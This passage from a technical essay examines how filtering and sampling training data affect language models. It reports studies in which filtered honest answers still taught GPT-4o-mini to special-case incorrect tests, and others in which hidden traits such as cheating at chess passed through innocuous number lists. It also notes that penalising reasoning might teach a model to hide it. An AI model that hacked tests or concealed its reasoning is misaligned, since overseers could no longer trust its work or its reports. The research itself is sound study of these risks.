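All three tasks, including the one on sepsis, are computer benchmarks. On the sepsis task, learning from simulated pairs took about a third as many labels as learning from recorded pairs, but three times as many as learning from pairs from the actual environment. Part of that gap comes from errors in the learned model of the environment, which the method with direct access to the environment could correct as it went along.

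This problem does not arise when a language model writes a single answer. The developer can sample the policy's responses at any time without a learned model to predict them, so only the human preference needs a substitute.

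## What can filtering not remove, and what does it wear away?

Filtered data can have side effects even if the judge labels every output correctly. Because a filter only multiplies each response's probability under its source, $q$, by its chance of acceptance, $a$, two responses with the same chance of acceptance keep their relative frequency:

$$\frac{p_{\text{kept}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{kept}}(y_2)} = \frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)} \quad \text{if } a(y_1) = a(y_2).$$

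Habits that the judge does not score can pass from the source into the training data. Repeated filtering also reduces variety, since each round leaves less for the next.

### Honest answers that teach hacking

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment with coding problems. Each problem's test cases included one that was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by hacking, which here meant adding a special case for a tested input. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model hacked 28% of the time.

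The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check caught two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 honest answers, each with its reasoning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the original system prompt reduced hacking, but fine-tuning on them without that prompt made the model hack more than before on new problems of the same kind.

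The reasoning in the kept answers probably explains much of this. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. One answer considered "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before giving correct code. The training data left out the system prompt, so the model learned to think about the tests without being prompted to.

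A made-up example shows how honest data can have this effect. Suppose a model thinks about gaming the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in half of those, so its hack rate is 5%. The system prompt raises the share of answers with such thoughts to 60%, and the model still hacks in half of them. After the filter removes the hacks, 43% of the remaining answers contain such thoughts. If the trained model also has these thoughts in 43% of its answers, but now hacks in only 30% of those, its hack rate rises from 5% to 13%. The same final rate would be an improvement for a model that started with a hack rate of 40%.

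Results on other models fit this pattern. Training on the same 146 answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Since the effect also appeared in other models, it cannot depend entirely on signals that affect only GPT-4o-mini.

The experiment doesn't rule out one reader's suggestion that filtering drops the problems where the model naturally hacks and keeps those where it talks about hacking but has little reason to do it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias but may not remove it. The researchers did not train on the code without the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the code alone would have any effect. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the mechanism explains why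 leading models hack today.

Developers can also use the mechanism to their advantage. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those answers as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This kept models from learning several kinds of misbehaviour that the training signal would otherwise have reinforced, including sycophancy and special-casing code to pass incorrect tests.

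### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also survive filtering when the remaining text has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
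2. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student", which is the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

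The filter misses the trait because the evidence is in how often each number appears across many lists. If a model normally includes 087 in 1% of its lists and the teacher includes it in 2%, then about 200 of 10,000 lists from the teacher will contain it, instead of 100. Training can pick up that difference even though every list looks ordinary.

Researchers disagree about why a shift in numbers should also produce a love of cats. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns an internal adjustment that approximates the teacher's system prompt.

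Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many directions it can change. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training.

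*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the role of LoRA. The earlier comparison used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so LoRA is not necessary for transfer. These tests used the same default system prompt in training and evaluation, so the finding about prompts still stands.

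The method can transfer more than favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at computer chess, then had it write number lists. The student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. However, it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which contain much more information than filtered text. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student trained only on the text of those answers improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

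A filter can introduce a similar bias through the preference pairs it keeps, even if it changes no labels and no model with the trait wrote any of the text. Logit-linear selection takes an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt such as "You really love owls," and keeps the pairs for which the prompt most increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. DPO on those pairs then makes the student more likely to show the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this works even when the student is a different model from the one used to select the pairs.

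Keeping the policy close to its reference does not prevent this transfer. Feng and colleagues found that raising DPO's $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it, and that the student barely acquired the trait at 0.02. They suggest that the hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that stronger penalties favour simple changes over memorising individual examples.

Checking the whole dataset may reveal what a filter on individual outputs misses. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied answers to ordinary instructions after a filter had removed every explicit reference to the teacher's bias. They converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning, subtracted those of clean answers and compared the difference with a list of possible topics. This method identified the bias's topic with a score of 0.83 when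 they knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Deleting bad outputs and penalising them

In standard sampling and filtering, the starting policy generates its own training data under ordinary prompts, so any traits that pass the filter are ones it already has. The risk is greater when the data comes from a model with extra instructions or a different training history. For example, Tencent fine-tuned the original checkpoint of its robot-planning model on reasoning generated by a version trained with reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that this transferred an unwanted trait, but the two versions shared a base model.

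The source also determines whether deleting bad outputs has the same effect as penalising them. Let $G$ be the good outputs and $B$ the bad ones. The fine-tuning update from the good outputs, up to a scaling factor, is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathbf{1}_G \nabla \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_q[\nabla \log \pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_q[\mathbf{1}_B \nabla \log \pi_\theta],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_G$ and $\mathbf{1}_B$ select the good and bad outputs. On the right-hand side, the first term moves the policy towards imitating the source in every respect, and the second makes the bad outputs less likely.

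The imitation term averages to zero when the outputs come from the current policy, so training on the good outputs and penalising the bad ones give the same average update. If the outputs come from a differently prompted model, the term remains and the policy also learns that model's other habits, which in the coding experiment include thinking about how to game the tests.

An online penalty can also reach hacks that first appear during training, whereas a fixed file of honest answers contains none to penalise.

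Preference pairs offer some protection even without fresh samples. If the chosen and rejected responses both discuss the tests, making that discussion more likely does little to lower the DPO loss. This is a prediction, because the coding experiment did not test pairs. Penalising suspicious reasoning directly, which the experiment also did not test, is riskier because a model could learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

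### How repeated filtering narrows the outputs

Repeated filtering reduces variety even when it passes on no hidden traits. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analysed this for image generators. Services such as Midjourney show users four images and let them pick one, and some of the chosen images end up in training datasets.

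In their model of the process, each round draws $K$ outputs and selects one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The next model trains only on the selected outputs. If $K$ is very large and each model fits its data perfectly, every round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the total to one. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

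This is the target policy with $\beta = 1/t$, so the KL penalty weakens just as it does in repeated DPO with a renewed reference policy. The four-response example shows the effect on variety:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Chance that two outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 9% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 68% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 20% | 75% | 40% |
| 3 | <1% | 1% | 9% | 90% | 18% |
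| 5 | <1% | <1% | 1% | 99% | 3% |

The first round removes little variety here because the best response is initially the rarest, but later rounds remove most of the variety. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$. Filtering therefore depends on differences in reward, which it gradually eliminates.

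In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. On tasks with a pass/fail checker, all correct answers have the same reward, so a perfect filter would preserve their full variety however many rounds it ran. In practice, a solution method that accounts for 10% of the correct answers to a problem will be missing from 16 correct samples about 19% of the time. If training then makes that method rarer, later rounds are even less likely to find it.

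Filtering can also narrow outputs in ways the reward does not target. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. They selected images by a classifier's confidence in its predicted category, regardless of which category that was. Over ten rounds, the proportions of images in each category became increasingly uneven.

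Mixing in original data limits the drift. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of filtered to original data in each round. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

$$-\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big).$$

With $K = 4$ and one filtered output for every six original ones, the limit is 0.69. The guarantee applies only while filtered outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the data, which is a small share for the batch sizes developers use. Mixing can still help beyond that range. With one filtered image for every two originals, which the guarantee covers only for $K = 2$, the CIFAR-10 categories stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

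Later work relaxes the assumption of a single fixed reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* shows that selecting outputs with several reward functions can reduce the collapse even without original data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes change along with the model, which adds the risk that preferences drift.

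### Does online training keep more variety?

Online training also narrows a model's outputs, and the amount of narrowing depends partly on the loss. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from a target distribution that removes a model's incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. This target has the same form as the limit Ferbach and colleagues derived. Fine-tuning on correct samples from the starting model minimises the forward KL divergence to the target, while reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty minimises the backward KL divergence to a close approximation of it.

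Suppose a theorem has two equally likely correct proofs, and a policy writes only one of them. The backward divergence from the target is $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning doesn't favor a policy that writes both proofs, because either policy earns full reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of losses that shifts from the forward divergence to the backward one as a parameter $\alpha$ goes from near 0 to near 1. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They measured how many of 200 new problems the model solved with one attempt and with up to 256.

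GRPO greatly improved single-attempt success, but the original model caught up by 16 attempts and then solved more problems. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the trained model beat the original at every number of attempts, and with 256 attempts it solved more problems than any other method. With $\alpha$ near 1, the method behaved much like GRPO. It made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but some hard problems that the original model could occasionally solve became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Adding a strong KL penalty to GRPO also preserved more variety but lowered single-attempt accuracy somewhat.

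These results show that the loss affects variety, but they don't show whether fresh samples do, because all the trained models learned from new samples throughout. Imitating correct answers doesn't guarantee variety. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, lost entropy faster than GRPO. Each new batch came from a policy that had already narrowed, a feedback loop that a single round of filtering avoids.

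Lanchantin and colleagues have come closest to comparing fixed and fresh samples directly, but they measured the offline policy's entropy on old responses instead of on responses it generated. A fair test would train both policies with the same loss and judge, then count how many different problems each can solve in many attempts. Until someone runs such a test, developers who need varied outputs have better evidence for changing the loss or limiting the number of rounds than for choosing offline over online training.
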